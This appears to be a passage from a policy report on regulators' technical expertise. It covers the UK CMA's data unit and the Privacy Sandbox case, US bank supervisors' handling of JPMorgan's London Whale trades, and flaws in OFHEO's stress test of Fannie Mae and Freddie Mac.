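The CMA's study of online platforms and digital advertising, which ran for a year from July 2019, was an early test of what the unit could do with legal powers. The CMA required Google and Microsoft's Bing to supply more than four terabytes of data for analyses of the scale of each company's search data, the value of targeted advertising and the fees Google charged in advertising sales.

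For the first analysis, both companies supplied every search made in the UK during one week. Searches can contain private details such as home addresses, so the CMA received them in hashed form. Hashing turns text into a code that is very hard to reverse. The same text always produces the same code, so the analysts could tell when people had typed the same words into both search engines without seeing the words.

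| Searches | Share that the other engine also received |
|---|---|
| Google's searches of median frequency | About 25% seen by Bing |
| Google's rarest 30% of searches | 0.95% seen by Bing |
| Bing's searches of median frequency | More than 80% seen by Google |
| Bing's rarest searches | More than 30% seen by Google |

Dividing the last figure by the second gives a ratio of more than 30, and Hunt concludes that Google's data on rare searches were over 30 times better than Bing's. The ratio measures how far each company's data covered the other's, not how much the extra data improved Google's results. Still, a search engine learns from what people click after a search, and Bing had no recent example of most of Google's rare queries. Finding this required data from both companies, and neither had any reason to give its data to the other.

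The second analysis used an experiment in which Google had switched off the cookies that let advertisers follow people between websites. Hunt says in his detailed account that this cut publishers' advertising revenue by about 70%, but in his summary he describes the same result as a 70% increase in price from targeting. That is a much smaller effect, because if revenue falls by 70% without cookies, cookies more than triple it.

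By 2020, the search findings had led the case team to consider making Google share data on searches and clicks with its rivals. The CMA lacked the power to act on the unit's analysis for more than four years, until it gained new powers over the largest technology companies at the start of 2025. It designated Google as subject to those powers that October. Its first requirements for Google focused on publishers' control over their content and on clearer search rankings, according to the CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

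### The Privacy Sandbox case

The CMA also learned through its advertising study of Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser. A cookie is a short piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser. A third-party cookie comes from another company with content on the page, such as an advertising firm, and lets that company recognise the same browser on other sites. Google proposed to replace these cookies with its own set of tools, called the Privacy Sandbox.

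The plan was meant to improve privacy, but publishers and advertising companies that competed with Google relied on the cookies. The CMA feared that Google would take tracking away from its rivals while keeping it for itself, and that advertisers would come to depend on tools Google controlled. It opened an investigation in January 2021, before the change took effect. Hunt estimated that advertisers spent at least $150 billion a year on the kind of advertising affected.

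To judge the plan, the CMA had to understand the replacements in detail. One would use a person's browsing history to work out a few broad interests and show advertisers only those. Another would tell an advertiser that someone had seen its advertisement and bought the product, but would hide who it was by combining many people's results, delaying the reports and adding random errors. Each of these design choices affected both privacy and how useful the tool was to Google's competitors.

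Here the unit departed from its usual practice and embedded three people, about an eighth of its casework staff, in the case team. They attended key meetings with the companies and helped economists make sure that Google's testing programme would measure the effects on competition. Hunt says an economist or a lawyer could "absolutely" have understood the technology, but more slowly and less well. The technologists' speed and depth mattered because Google was still designing the tools.

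In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google on its plan to replace third-party cookies in Chrome. Google had to consult other companies, involve the CMA and the UK's data protection regulator in designing the replacements, and avoid favouring its own advertising business. It also had to limit its own use of data after removing the cookies, and to wait before removing them while the CMA decided whether to reopen the case. The commitments gave the CMA a form of access between what it could compel with an information power and what a company might give voluntarily, because Google had offered the terms but could not withdraw them without the CMA's consent.

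In July 2024 Google announced that it would keep third-party cookies after all and show Chrome users a prompt asking whether to restrict them. The CMA replied that its concerns remained and began to consider new terms. In April 2025 Google dropped the planned prompt, and in May it asked the CMA to end the commitments. In June the CMA published test results showing that publishers would earn materially less with the new tools than with cookies.

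All 15 organisations that responded to the CMA's consultation opposed releasing Google from its commitments. They worried that Google could revive its plan to remove the cookies or restrict tracking in other ways, and that they would know less about its intentions. The CMA (2025) answered that these changes were hypothetical and that its concerns had depended on the plan, and it released Google in its decision of 17 October 2025. On the same day Google announced that it was retiring several of the main tools.

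The technologists helped the CMA negotiate detailed conditions before any harm occurred and supervise Google's work for three years and eight months. Their effect on Google is harder to establish. When the CMA (2025) proposed releasing Google from the commitments, it said that they had protected competition by stopping Google from favouring its own services. But Google may have abandoned the plan for other reasons, and the tracking that the plan was meant to reduce continues because cookies remain.

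MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments* reported that Movement for an Open Web, the campaign group whose complaint had started the case, called the end of the commitments "a victory for the Open Web". AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants To Wash Its Hands Of The Privacy Sandbox* was more critical of the supervision, noting that "a lot of people were writing a lot of reports". Neither article assessed the technologists' work. The CMA had spent scarce specialist time learning about products that Google then withdrew, although some of what its staff learned about online advertising should be useful in later cases.

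### The unit in a shrinking agency

Karen Croxson, who also came from the Financial Conduct Authority, took over the unit in September 2023. Croxson had earlier worked at McKinsey and its data science firm, QuantumBlack. At first Croxson was to report to the chief economic adviser, according to Research Live's *FCA head of research joins the CMA*. Croxson joined the senior executive team in April 2024, according to the CMA's *Chief Data, Technology and Insight Officer* page. The job now includes the CMA's internal computer systems, which were mostly outside Hunt's responsibilities.

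By May 2026 the CMA listed a Data, Technology and Insights group, with two senior directors under Croxson. The 2026 recruitment notice describes much the same mix of professions as in Hunt's time, from data engineers to behavioural scientists. The CMA's annual report and list of senior staff do not give a headcount for the group. A total that included the agency's IT staff would be hard to compare with Hunt's figure of almost 50.

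The CMA as a whole has shrunk since 2025. Its staff grew from 875 in March 2022 to about 1,130 in March 2025, then fell to 1,001 in March 2026. By July 2026 it had 949 full-time equivalents on its payroll, according to its monthly staffing data. In the year to March 2026, it made 73 payments under a voluntary exit scheme but its staff fell by about 130, so many others must have left without being replaced.

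The CMA spent £136.1 million that year, 1% less than the year before, and left £12.3 million of its budget unused even though money was tight. It attributes this partly to an efficiency plan and partly to delays in projects, including some to modernise its technology. It publishes staffing figures by grade, not by profession, so they do not show how many technologists left. A voluntary exit scheme is particularly risky for a technical unit, because the people who can most easily find other jobs have the most reason to take the money.

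In 2025 the government also gave the CMA new priorities in a formal statement known as a strategic steer, asking it to favour economic growth and investment wherever it had discretion. The government told the CMA to concentrate on clear and direct effects in the UK and to think carefully before taking up global issues. Hunt had considered the Privacy Sandbox case important partly because Google's changes would affect billions of people worldwide. A similar proposal today would need a stronger argument based on British interests.

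The CMA remains legally independent, but it has adopted these priorities. Its *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) describes economic growth and household prosperity as its end goal. *CMA's 5-Point Plan Signals Shift In Enforcement Priorities* (Hobson, Caro and Pyrtek, 2026) notes that earlier plans put more emphasis on digital markets. It attributes the shift partly to the steer and partly to a 2024 law that lets the CMA fine companies for breaking consumer law without first going to court.

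The CMA still needs technical staff after that shift. Its recent consumer cases concern fake reviews, hidden online fees and misleading countdown offers, and the unit's earlier work helps it investigate all three. The agency reports using AI agents to find harm to consumers on a large scale and data analysis to look for rigged bids for public contracts. It plans to invest further in its technical capability, according to White & Case's *CMA Charts a New Course for 2026/27*. In early 2026, after a year of cutting its workforce, it was also advertising for a lead data engineer. The CMA's experience so far supports Hunt's 2022 prediction that regulators would keep needing technologists even if their attention moved away from the largest technology companies.

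### The Digital Markets Unit

The CMA's Digital Markets Unit is separate from the data unit. It runs the regime for companies with "strategic market status", a designation that lets the CMA set rules for how the very largest technology firms behave. It belongs to a directorate under Will Hayter, while the data specialists work for Croxson. The two units work together. In Hunt's time, for example, the data unit researched new technologies, and the Digital Markets Unit took the lead in discussing them with outsiders and producing formal studies of them.

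The Digital Markets Unit's staff fell by 16% after it gained its powers at the start of 2025, according to figures released under freedom of information law and reported in March 2026 (Menon, 2026, *Digital markets unit at UK’s CMA has shrunk since getting powers*). The CMA as a whole lost 14% of its staff in the year to November 2025 (Menon, 2026, *Workforce at UK CMA shrinks 14% amid exit program*), so the unit does not seem to have been singled out. The 16% figure does not measure a loss of technical skill, because the CMA's data scientists and engineers belong mainly to its data unit.

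But the Digital Markets Unit's work was increasing as its staff declined. In October 2025 the CMA made its first three designations, covering Google's search business and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google. It met more than 170 companies and other interested groups during the investigations that led to them. In May 2026 it opened a fourth investigation, into Microsoft's business software, and in October it proposed to designate Microsoft too (*Proposed decision*, 2026).

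Menon noted that critics were already accusing the CMA of weak enforcement. On mobile platforms, the CMA had accepted commitments from Apple and Google instead of imposing requirements, and defended this as faster. Either a smaller staff or the government's request for a lighter approach might lead an agency to prefer negotiated terms, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish the two effects.

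The designated companies pay towards the cost of regulating them. The CMA set a charge of £6.8 million for the six months from October 2025. But it has to pass all of that money to the Treasury, so the charge can fund extra posts only if Parliament also raises the CMA's budget.

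## Bank examiners and modelling specialists inside large US banks

Bank supervisors stay with the same firms for years, unlike specialists at the FTC and the CMA, who move from case to case. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises nationally chartered banks, while the Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own them. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale E* (Zeissler and Metrick, 2019) reports that in 2011 the OCC had 3,700 employees and kept examiners permanently inside the 19 biggest banks.

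### Resident examiners and central specialists

In 2012, about 65 OCC examiners and related staff worked on site at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank. They read the bank's internal reports, met its managers and carried out about 60 examinations a year, each covering one area of the business and lasting three to six weeks. After each examination, the OCC sent the bank a letter that could contain recommendations, which the bank was free to ignore, or "matters requiring attention", which it had to correct. These details come from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

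The OCC trains most of its examiners itself. They need about five years on average to gain full accreditation, according to an international review published by the OCC (2013). Resident examiners come to know one bank well, but they usually need a specialist's help with the mathematics of a trading model. The OCC therefore has a central group of modelling specialists, the Risk Analysis Division, whose economists have examined banks' models since the 1990s. At that time, regulators were beginning to let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses, so a model that understated risk could directly reduce a bank's safety margin. The division's staff join resident examiners on examination teams.

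One common model estimates value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in 100. A specialist can test the model by comparing its estimates with actual results. If the model is accurate, losses should exceed the estimate on two or three days out of 250, which is about a year of trading. If its estimates are only half the true figure, and daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses will exceed them on about 12% of days, or some 30 times a year. Under international rules, supervisors presume that a model is flawed once losses have exceeded its estimates ten times in that period.

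This test takes months to reveal an error, so specialists also check a model's reasoning, data and calculations before the bank relies on it. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve told banks to assign these checks to people who had not built the model. The OCC's specialists cannot look at everything a bank does, so the arrangement works only if, as at the CMA, the staff already assigned to the work recognise when to ask for help.

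### The London Whale trades

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, about $350 billion by 2012. From 2006, a small London-based group within it also traded credit derivatives. In the simplest kind, one party pays a regular fee for protection, and the other compensates it if a particular company defaults. The bank described the group's Synthetic Credit Portfolio as a hedge, because protection gains value when borrowers get into trouble and the bank's loans lose value.

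The OCC could not veto the portfolio, but it could have monitored it. For years, the OCC barely knew the portfolio existed. JPMorgan renamed and regrouped its Chief Investment Office's investments several times, and the OCC did not receive a report that named the portfolio until January 2012.

In 2010, an examination came close to finding the problem when the OCC required the office to document its investment policies and decisions. Ina Drew, who ran the office, argued with the lead trading examiner for 45 minutes and, by the OCC's account, complained that the agency was trying to "destroy" the business. Drew recalled the conversation as a good two-way discussion. In a written reply in January 2011, she promised better records for the office's main portfolio but did not mention the group of investments that contained the credit derivatives. The OCC missed the omission and postponed its check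 on the correction, due by December 2011, until autumn 2012.

During 2011 the portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion, measured by the face value of its contracts. The office exceeded its limit on stress losses (estimated losses in a specified bad scenario) eight times in the first half of the year, and one breach lasted seven weeks. The bank notified the OCC of the breaches but gave no details when examiners asked about the cause, and the examiners did not follow up. In November the portfolio made about $400 million when American Airlines went bankrupt. The position had no link to any loan the bank had made, so the profit was a sign that the traders were betting on defaults instead of hedging. The OCC did not ask about the source of the profit.

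On 31 January 2012 the office's finance chief told examiners that the risk-weighted assets of its trading book, a measure that counts riskier assets more heavily, would fall from $70 billion to $40 billion. The examiners assumed that the bank would sell positions. But a few days earlier the traders had proposed keeping the protection they had bought on risky companies and offsetting it by selling huge amounts of protection on safer ones. The finance chief later said he had not known how the traders planned to make the reduction. By the end of March the portfolio had tripled to $157 billion and lost $719 million.

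### Missing reports and unused warnings

The OCC had several regular sources of information about the office. In early 2012 all of them failed to alert it:

| Information | What reached the OCC | What the OCC did |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly management report | Nothing on the office from January to April | Asked in April and promptly received it |
| Monthly check of asset values | Nothing for February or March | Asked on 13 April and received it that day |
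| Monthly profits and losses | A total that hid the portfolio's losses | Asked for details in May |
| Notices of breached risk limits | Notices covering all five of the portfolio's limits | Asked about them on 19 April and accepted the bank's answer |

The missing reports were easy to get once someone asked. Earlier that year, the bank had also stopped sending daily profit figures for its investment bank, because its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, thought the OCC was getting too much information. The OCC noticed, complained and got the figures back in less than a week. It probably responded faster in that case because examiners used the daily figures in their work and rarely needed the investment office's monthly reports.

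The notices of breached limits should have been harder to overlook. By April the office had exceeded one limit, on its sensitivity to credit prices, for 71 days and by more than 1,000%. The OCC stored the notices in a central database, but the Senate subcommittee found no evidence that examiners had used them in their routine work.

Another warning came in January, when the office exceeded the value-at-risk limit for the whole bank on four consecutive days. On 27 January the bank introduced a new model that cut the office's estimated risk by about half, but it left the office's own limit unchanged, so the traders could take roughly twice as much risk as before. The bank had told the OCC about both the breach and the coming change by e-mail. JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that a spreadsheet formula in the new model mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average,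 which made price movements look half as large as they were. The OCC's modelling specialists could have looked for such an error, but apparently nobody at the agency asked at the time why the new figure was so much lower.

The portfolio received less attention than the figure of 65 resident staff suggests. The lead trading examiner's team of ten spent most of its time on the investment bank, and only some of its members had duties for the investment office. None of those members was an expert in derivatives until about April 2012. The OCC also had examiners in London, some of whom knew derivatives, but it never assigned them to examine the office's operations there. Zeissler and Metrick count five London examiners among the 65 people at JPMorgan, but those five also helped examine several other large US banks, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OCC Needs to Strengthen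 Supervision of Trading Activities* (2014).

The OCC had put its staff where it thought the risk was. It understood the investment office's credit trading to be low-risk hedging, and the investment bank held more assets. That choice was defensible in 2010. By early 2012 the breached limits gave the OCC good reason to reconsider, but nobody was responsible for checking its original judgment against them.

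### After the trades became public

On 6 April 2012 Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a JPMorgan trader in London had taken positions so large that they were distorting the market. Other traders called him the "London Whale". The news surprised the OCC, which asked the bank for details. The bank sent a table of positions that examiners privately called "useless".

The bank still described the portfolio as a hedge, although its own table showed it had sold more protection than it had bought, so the portfolio would lose money in the same conditions as the bank's loans. On 16 April the bank told regulators that the portfolio had lost $580 million in the first quarter. Its internal records showed a first-quarter loss of $719 million, and total losses had by then reached $1.25 billion. When an examiner asked about the breached limits three days later, the bank replied that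 it was working on more sensible ones. An internal OCC e-mail of 23 April described the matter as closed.

Two days later the OCC received a summary showing losses of $1.4 billion. Zeissler and Metrick write that the examiner who would normally have analysed it was on holiday, and that the OCC had not asked a colleague to cover. On 4 May the bank telephoned the OCC to report larger losses, six days before it had to disclose them to investors. By the end of the year the portfolio had lost $6.2 billion.

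The OCC then assigned two derivatives experts to the case, lowered its rating of the bank's management and ordered 20 corrections. In 2013 it fined JPMorgan $300 million, part of $1.02 billion in penalties from five regulators. In new procedures dated March 2014, the OCC told examiners at banks with large, complex trading operations that they should generally review profits, losses and breached limits every day. Examiners also had to set a deadline for each required correction and check progress every quarter.

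It is uncertain whether earlier action would have saved much money. The Treasury Office of Inspector General concluded that a stronger and faster response "may have limited the losses", and the OCC's confidential review of its own work reached similar findings. The bank also made the OCC's job much harder, and one examiner told the Senate that it had lied to its regulator. The loss was survivable, at about 3% of JPMorgan's equity in a year when the bank still earned $21.3 billion, but the OCC could not have known in March that the losses would stop at $6.2 billion.

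### Examinations the Federal Reserve never held

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised JPMorgan's holding company, had noticed risks in the investment office years earlier. Its examiners planned a review of the office's trading in 2008 and an examination of its governance and risk management in 2010. In between, a Federal Reserve team comparing several banks recommended a full examination. None of the three took place, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014).

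The financial crisis explains part of this. The New York Fed began supervising Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley in September 2008 and had to create a team for each. JPMorgan was healthier than its rivals, so its supervisors had trouble arguing for more staff. The New York Fed also kept poor track of its plans, and the inspector general could find no record of why it had not followed the 2009 recommendation.

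The New York Fed also did not tell the OCC what it had planned or why, even though the two teams shared office space at the bank. Relations were tense, and the OCC had once refused to let New York Fed examiners join an examination of the investment office.

In summer 2011 the New York Fed reorganised its supervision of large banks and replaced almost the whole JPMorgan team. Two people stayed, and neither had worked on the investment office's governance or trading risks. The new team had about six weeks to take over, although its predecessors remained available for questions. A senior OCC examiner who had joined an experienced team told the inspector general that getting to know JPMorgan had still taken about 18 months. By that measure, the New York Fed's new examiners would have known the bank well enough around the start of 2013.

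The team also spent much of its time on the Federal Reserve's new annual stress tests, which calculated the losses each large bank would suffer in a severe recession. The tests provided some reassurance because they showed that JPMorgan could survive losses about four and a half times as large as those from the London trades.

Both the old team and the new one relied heavily on particular individuals. When the inspector general's staff asked about the investment office, people at the New York Fed routinely referred them to the same colleague. The inspector general traced this to a shortage of people with specialised skills and recommended that the Federal Reserve consider whether New York needed more experts in market risk and modelling. The Federal Reserve agreed that New York might need more, but pointed out that such experts could work for the whole Federal Reserve System instead of one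 regional bank.

The New York Fed disputed much of the criticism, arguing that the inspector general was second-guessing its priorities and that the OCC had repeatedly assured it in reports that the office's controls worked well. The inspector general answered that the New York Fed's own examiners had found reasons to doubt those reports, but conceded that nobody could say whether the missing examinations would have uncovered the problem. The inspector general had also interviewed more than 35 people after the losses, when a plan to examine the office looked far more important than it had in 2008. The stronger finding is that the New York Fed had identified the right part of the bank to examine, but within a few years almost nobody on its JPMorgan team knew why.

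### Beim's study of deference to banks

Concern about resident examiners predated the London trades. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, to study what its supervisors could learn from the financial crisis. Beim (2014) described the assignment to a Senate committee.

Beim's study found that examiners depended on good relations with bankers to do their work, and often believed that avoiding confrontation helped. It also found "excessive deference to banks" (quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed*, 2014), which made supervisors slower to look for problems and less forceful in following them up. One supervisor told Beim he had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

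Beim's interviewees attributed the deference only partly to working inside banks. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports that examiners found it demoralising when a bank complained about them and their own managers failed to back them. Some blamed the deference on a lack of seniority and training. Beim also thought the New York Fed discouraged independent thinking. Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's 'intensely deferential' regulatory culture* quotes him as saying that employees who spoke out were "frequently hammered down". Moving examiners to another building would do little to fix these problems.

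The study provides good evidence that New York Fed supervisors deferred to banks. Its evidence that working inside the banks caused this deference is weak, because it drew on interviews at one institution just after a crisis and had no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere.

The OCC's experience at JPMorgan is similarly mixed. Its examiner-in-charge said that the bank commonly resisted findings and that executives had once called examiners "stupid". In early 2012 the most junior trading examiner expected to meet one risk manager but found the heads of risk from every part of the bank, who attacked his conclusions. The OCC still sent its letter with those conclusions largely unchanged. But it gave up when the bank would not explain why it had breached its limits. The junior examiner's conclusions came from a finished examination, whereas the staff asking about the limits had only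 asked for an explanation. Examiners may find it easier to stand up to a bank when they have done enough analysis to know that it is wrong.

The OCC's funding is another possible reason for its deference. The agency receives no money from Congress and charges fees to banks, which can leave by switching to a state charter. Zeissler and Metrick ask whether this puts the agency in a dilemma. JPMorgan's bank had switched from a state to a national charter in 2004, which made the OCC its main supervisor. There is no public evidence that fees influenced the OCC's handling of the London trades.

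The New York Fed had already begun hiring when Beim started work. It expanded its bank supervision group by 18% in 2009, with most of the new posts in risk management and in the teams that dealt directly with banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009). Many recruits came from industry, and the memorandum warned that they could take time to learn to think like supervisors. The 2011 reorganisation addressed one of the weaknesses Beim's interviewees had described by putting more senior staff on the JPMorgan team, but the team also lost its knowledge of the investment office as a result.

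### Should examiners work inside the bank?

After the London losses, the OCC invited current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore to review its work. Their December 2013 report recommended moving most resident examiners out of the banks and into shared OCC offices, and rotating all examiners regularly. The OCC already rotated its examiners-in-charge every five years, but some of their staff stayed at one bank for much longer.

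The reviewers worried that long-serving residents would "get stale" and grow too close to the bank's middle managers. They also thought an examiner who had seen only one bank might assume its controls were adequate, having no others to compare them with. In shared offices, examiners of different banks could exchange information, and scarce specialists could work on several banks in turn. The reviewers' own agencies kept more of their specialists in central teams. At one of them, specialists spent more than 30% of their large-bank review time comparing banks.

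The reviewers also found that the OCC's lead experts, who each followed one type of risk across all the large banks, had no clear way to influence the examination plan for a particular bank or to appeal when they disagreed with its examiner-in-charge. They wanted more specialists to report directly to these experts. If an expert in trading risk had received the limit notices from every large bank in early 2012, JPMorgan's would probably have stood out. The OCC later looked for similar trading at other large banks and found nothing of comparable scale or complexity.

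The reviewers' evidence for moving examiners was weaker. They spent about a week on site and said they had not analysed any area in depth. The OCC had chosen the reviewers' countries partly because the large banks there had come through the financial crisis well, but those banks differed from American ones in many ways besides where their supervisors worked.

The arguments for stationing examiners inside banks are speed and access. The reviewers themselves accepted that residence made it easier to reach managers and use the bank's information systems, and they wanted to keep it on a much smaller scale. A resident examiner can ask a trader about an odd number the same day and may hear about a new product before it appears in any report. Banks told the reviewers that they valued the frequent contact, although a bank might like having familiar examiners for the wrong reasons.

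The London trades do not settle whether examiners should work inside the bank or from a shared office. Being inside the bank in New York did not help the OCC much with traders in London, but the missing reports and the limit notices were electronic, and examiners could have overlooked them just as easily from a shared office. Sharing an office also does not guarantee that people share information, as the OCC and New York Fed teams at JPMorgan had shown.

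In 2014 the OCC adopted five-year rotation for its large-bank examiners. If an examiner needs 18 months to learn a bank and leaves after five years, learning takes up 30% of the posting. In a team of 65 with evenly spaced rotations, about 20 people would be learning at any time. The real loss of working time should be smaller, because someone who has examined one large bank will learn the next one faster, and comparing banks is part of the purpose of rotation. Spacing the moves is essential. The New York Fed's 2011 reorganisation had much the same effect as rotating an entire team at once, and the OCC's reviewers had advised staggering the departures of senior staff.

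Reviewers judged in a 2016 follow-up that the OCC's supervision had improved, but the agency had made many changes since 2013, so it is unclear from their review how much rotation contributed. During President Trump's first term, the OCC dropped its plan to move examiners out of the banks before completing it, as reported in Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. The question of whether to station examiners inside the firms they examine now also arises in AI, where outside evaluators work inside some companies.

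### Supervisory hours and bank risk

Case histories mostly concern failures, so they cannot show whether more supervision usually makes banks safer. Comparing heavily supervised banks with lightly supervised ones would also mislead, because supervisors spend more time on risky banks. The banks with the most supervision could look the most dangerous even if supervision works.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, then economists at the New York Fed, found a way around this in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, published in 2020. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, each with its own supervisors, so a bank can be among the largest in its district while a bank of the same size ranks far lower in another. Using supervisors' time records, the economists showed that supervisors spent more hours on the largest banks in their district, even after accounting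 for size, complexity and risk. They then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in their own districts.

The banks that received more attention from supervisors had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they suffered less during industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This evidence that supervisors' time reduces risk is better than any single case, and it weakens the common objection that closer supervision holds banks back.

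The method works only if the matched banks differ in no important way except their rank. A district's top-ranked bank might, for example, be more cautious because it is prominent locally. The largest banks are also hard to match, since every bank of JPMorgan's size ranks near the top of its district. The study also measured hours without separating modelling specialists from generalists, or time inside a bank from time at an office. It supports having enough supervisors, but does not show which kind to hire or where to put them.

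### The staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

US bank regulators have since moved to cut supervisors. In spring 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, planned to cut about 1,250 jobs, roughly a fifth of its workforce, as part of the administration's drive to shrink the federal government. In October Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that the supervision division at its Washington headquarters would shrink by about 30%, from nearly 500 people to about 350, by the end of 2026. The cut did not directly apply to the regional reserve banks, which employ most of the Federal Reserve's examiners.

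Bowman presented the reduction as a way to simplify the division's structure and make it more efficient. It accompanied new principles under which examiners were to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation that did not threaten a bank's safety.

The London trades lend some support to that approach. The OCC was conducting about 60 examinations a year at JPMorgan, yet nobody followed up the limit notices, which concerned the kind of financial risk Bowman had in mind. But the OCC's best early chance to discover the portfolio was its 2010 demand that the investment office document its decisions, which would have looked like a complaint about paperwork at the time.

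The Federal Reserve planned to rely largely on voluntary departures and retirements. This avoids dismissals but, as with the CMA's exit scheme, the agency does not choose who leaves.

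## Financial supervisors that built their own risk models

The OCC's specialists check models that banks have built. A supervisor can also build its own model and calculate each firm's risk, so that a firm cannot lower its capital requirement by choosing optimistic assumptions. The supervisor then has to keep the model accurate, which takes skilled staff, detailed data and the freedom to change it.

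Two US supervisors have set capital requirements using stress tests they built themselves. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) applied its test to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from 2002 until both failed in 2008. The Federal Reserve has tested the largest banks since 2009.

### OFHEO's ten-year stress test

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, keep some, and sell the rest to investors with a guarantee against default. In mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US mortgage debt. Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) in 1992 to supervise them and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test. It published proposals in 1996 and 1999, completed the rule in 2001 and began applying it in 2002.

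Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, describe how the test worked:

1. OFHEO estimated how often borrowers default or repay early, using a sample of loans made between 1979 and 1997. Its model took account of the age of the loan, its size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth.
2. It adjusted these estimates to fit a benchmark that Congress had defined, the worst losses on record in a group of neighbouring states. OFHEO identified these as the losses on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984.
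3. Every quarter it ran the companies' current loans through the model for ten years of bad conditions. House prices followed the path they had taken in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993, and interest rates either rose or fell sharply.
4. It compared the resulting losses with the companies' income, worked out how much capital they would need to survive all ten years, and added 30% for management and operational risks.

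Income matters because the companies charged a fee for each guarantee, averaging about 0.2% of the loan per year. On $1 trillion of mortgages, that is about $2 billion in the first year, and less later as borrowers repay. If the model predicted few defaults, the fees could cover all the losses, and the test would require no capital against those losses.

Observers called the test "state of the art" when it began. Three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded in a paper that Fannie Mae published that a company that met the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control. The Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

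### Re-running the test

OFHEO never re-estimated its model after 1999. To measure the effect, Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. They fed the original model the house prices and interest rates that actually followed, so that any error would come from the model and not from the scenario. For the end of 2007, the model predicted that about 0.5% of the mortgages would default over two years. The actual rate was about 2%, and it reached 2.5% in 2008. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times what the model predicted.

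They then re-estimated the same model every quarter, using only the previous seven years of loans. This alone cut the errors by about half after 2006, because borrowers' behaviour had changed. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of their house's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

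A third version added credit scores, missing loan paperwork and local unemployment, and replaced regional house prices with county ones. Unemployment and county house prices improved the forecasts most. Credit scores and missing paperwork, which feature heavily in popular accounts of the mortgage crisis, made little difference.

The economists ran each version through OFHEO's own ten-year scenario. For comparison, the law required the companies to hold capital of at least 45 basis points (0.45%) of the mortgages they guaranteed, or $4.5 billion for every $1 trillion.

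| Model | When expected losses passed the legal minimum | Expected losses when the companies failed | On $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 51 basis points | $5.1 billion |
| Re-estimated each quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 170 basis points | $17 billion |
| Re-estimated and extended | Near the end of 2007 | About 370 basis points | $37 billion |

The extended model's estimate is about seven times the original's and eight times the legal minimum. But the better models gave only about nine months' more warning, and by late 2007 house prices were already falling. OFHEO would have had to make both companies raise a lot of capital quickly or lend less, which could have deepened the crisis.

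Part of the delay came from OFHEO's scenario, in which house prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new loans are most likely to go bad, and then fell by 11%. In the real crash they fell by almost 18%. Given the actual path of prices, the extended model would have put expected losses at 67 basis points in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the failure, though nobody knew that path at the time. Frame and colleagues criticise OFHEO for assuming ten quarters of rising prices, but not for missing a fall with no national precedent.

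The test also covered only loans the companies already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. OFHEO had considered adding future loans, but GAO advised against it in 2002 because any assumption about them would be speculative.

### What better modellers could and could not have fixed

Re-estimating the model was routine work. Three economists and two research assistants did it with commercial data, while OFHEO could use the companies' own records. The team had the advantage of knowing which loans had gone bad, but re-estimating a model on recent data requires no foresight. OFHEO had already built a model that specialists admired, so a lack of skill does not explain why it went so long without re-estimating it.

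Frame and colleagues put more weight on the law. Congress required OFHEO to set the test through formal rulemaking, with public comment, and to make it specific enough that anyone with the data could reproduce it. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", because the companies had to be able to predict their own requirements. The agency published every equation and parameter. To change one, it would have had to propose a new rule and defend it against two companies that could calculate exactly how much the change would cost them.

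Those companies were unusually powerful. They spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and Fannie Mae ran more than 50 local offices to maintain relations with members of Congress. OFHEO needed a new appropriation from Congress every year and was chronically short of money. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, its initial 2005 budget included a provision withholding funds until the president replaced its director. Hiring more economists would not have protected OFHEO against that.

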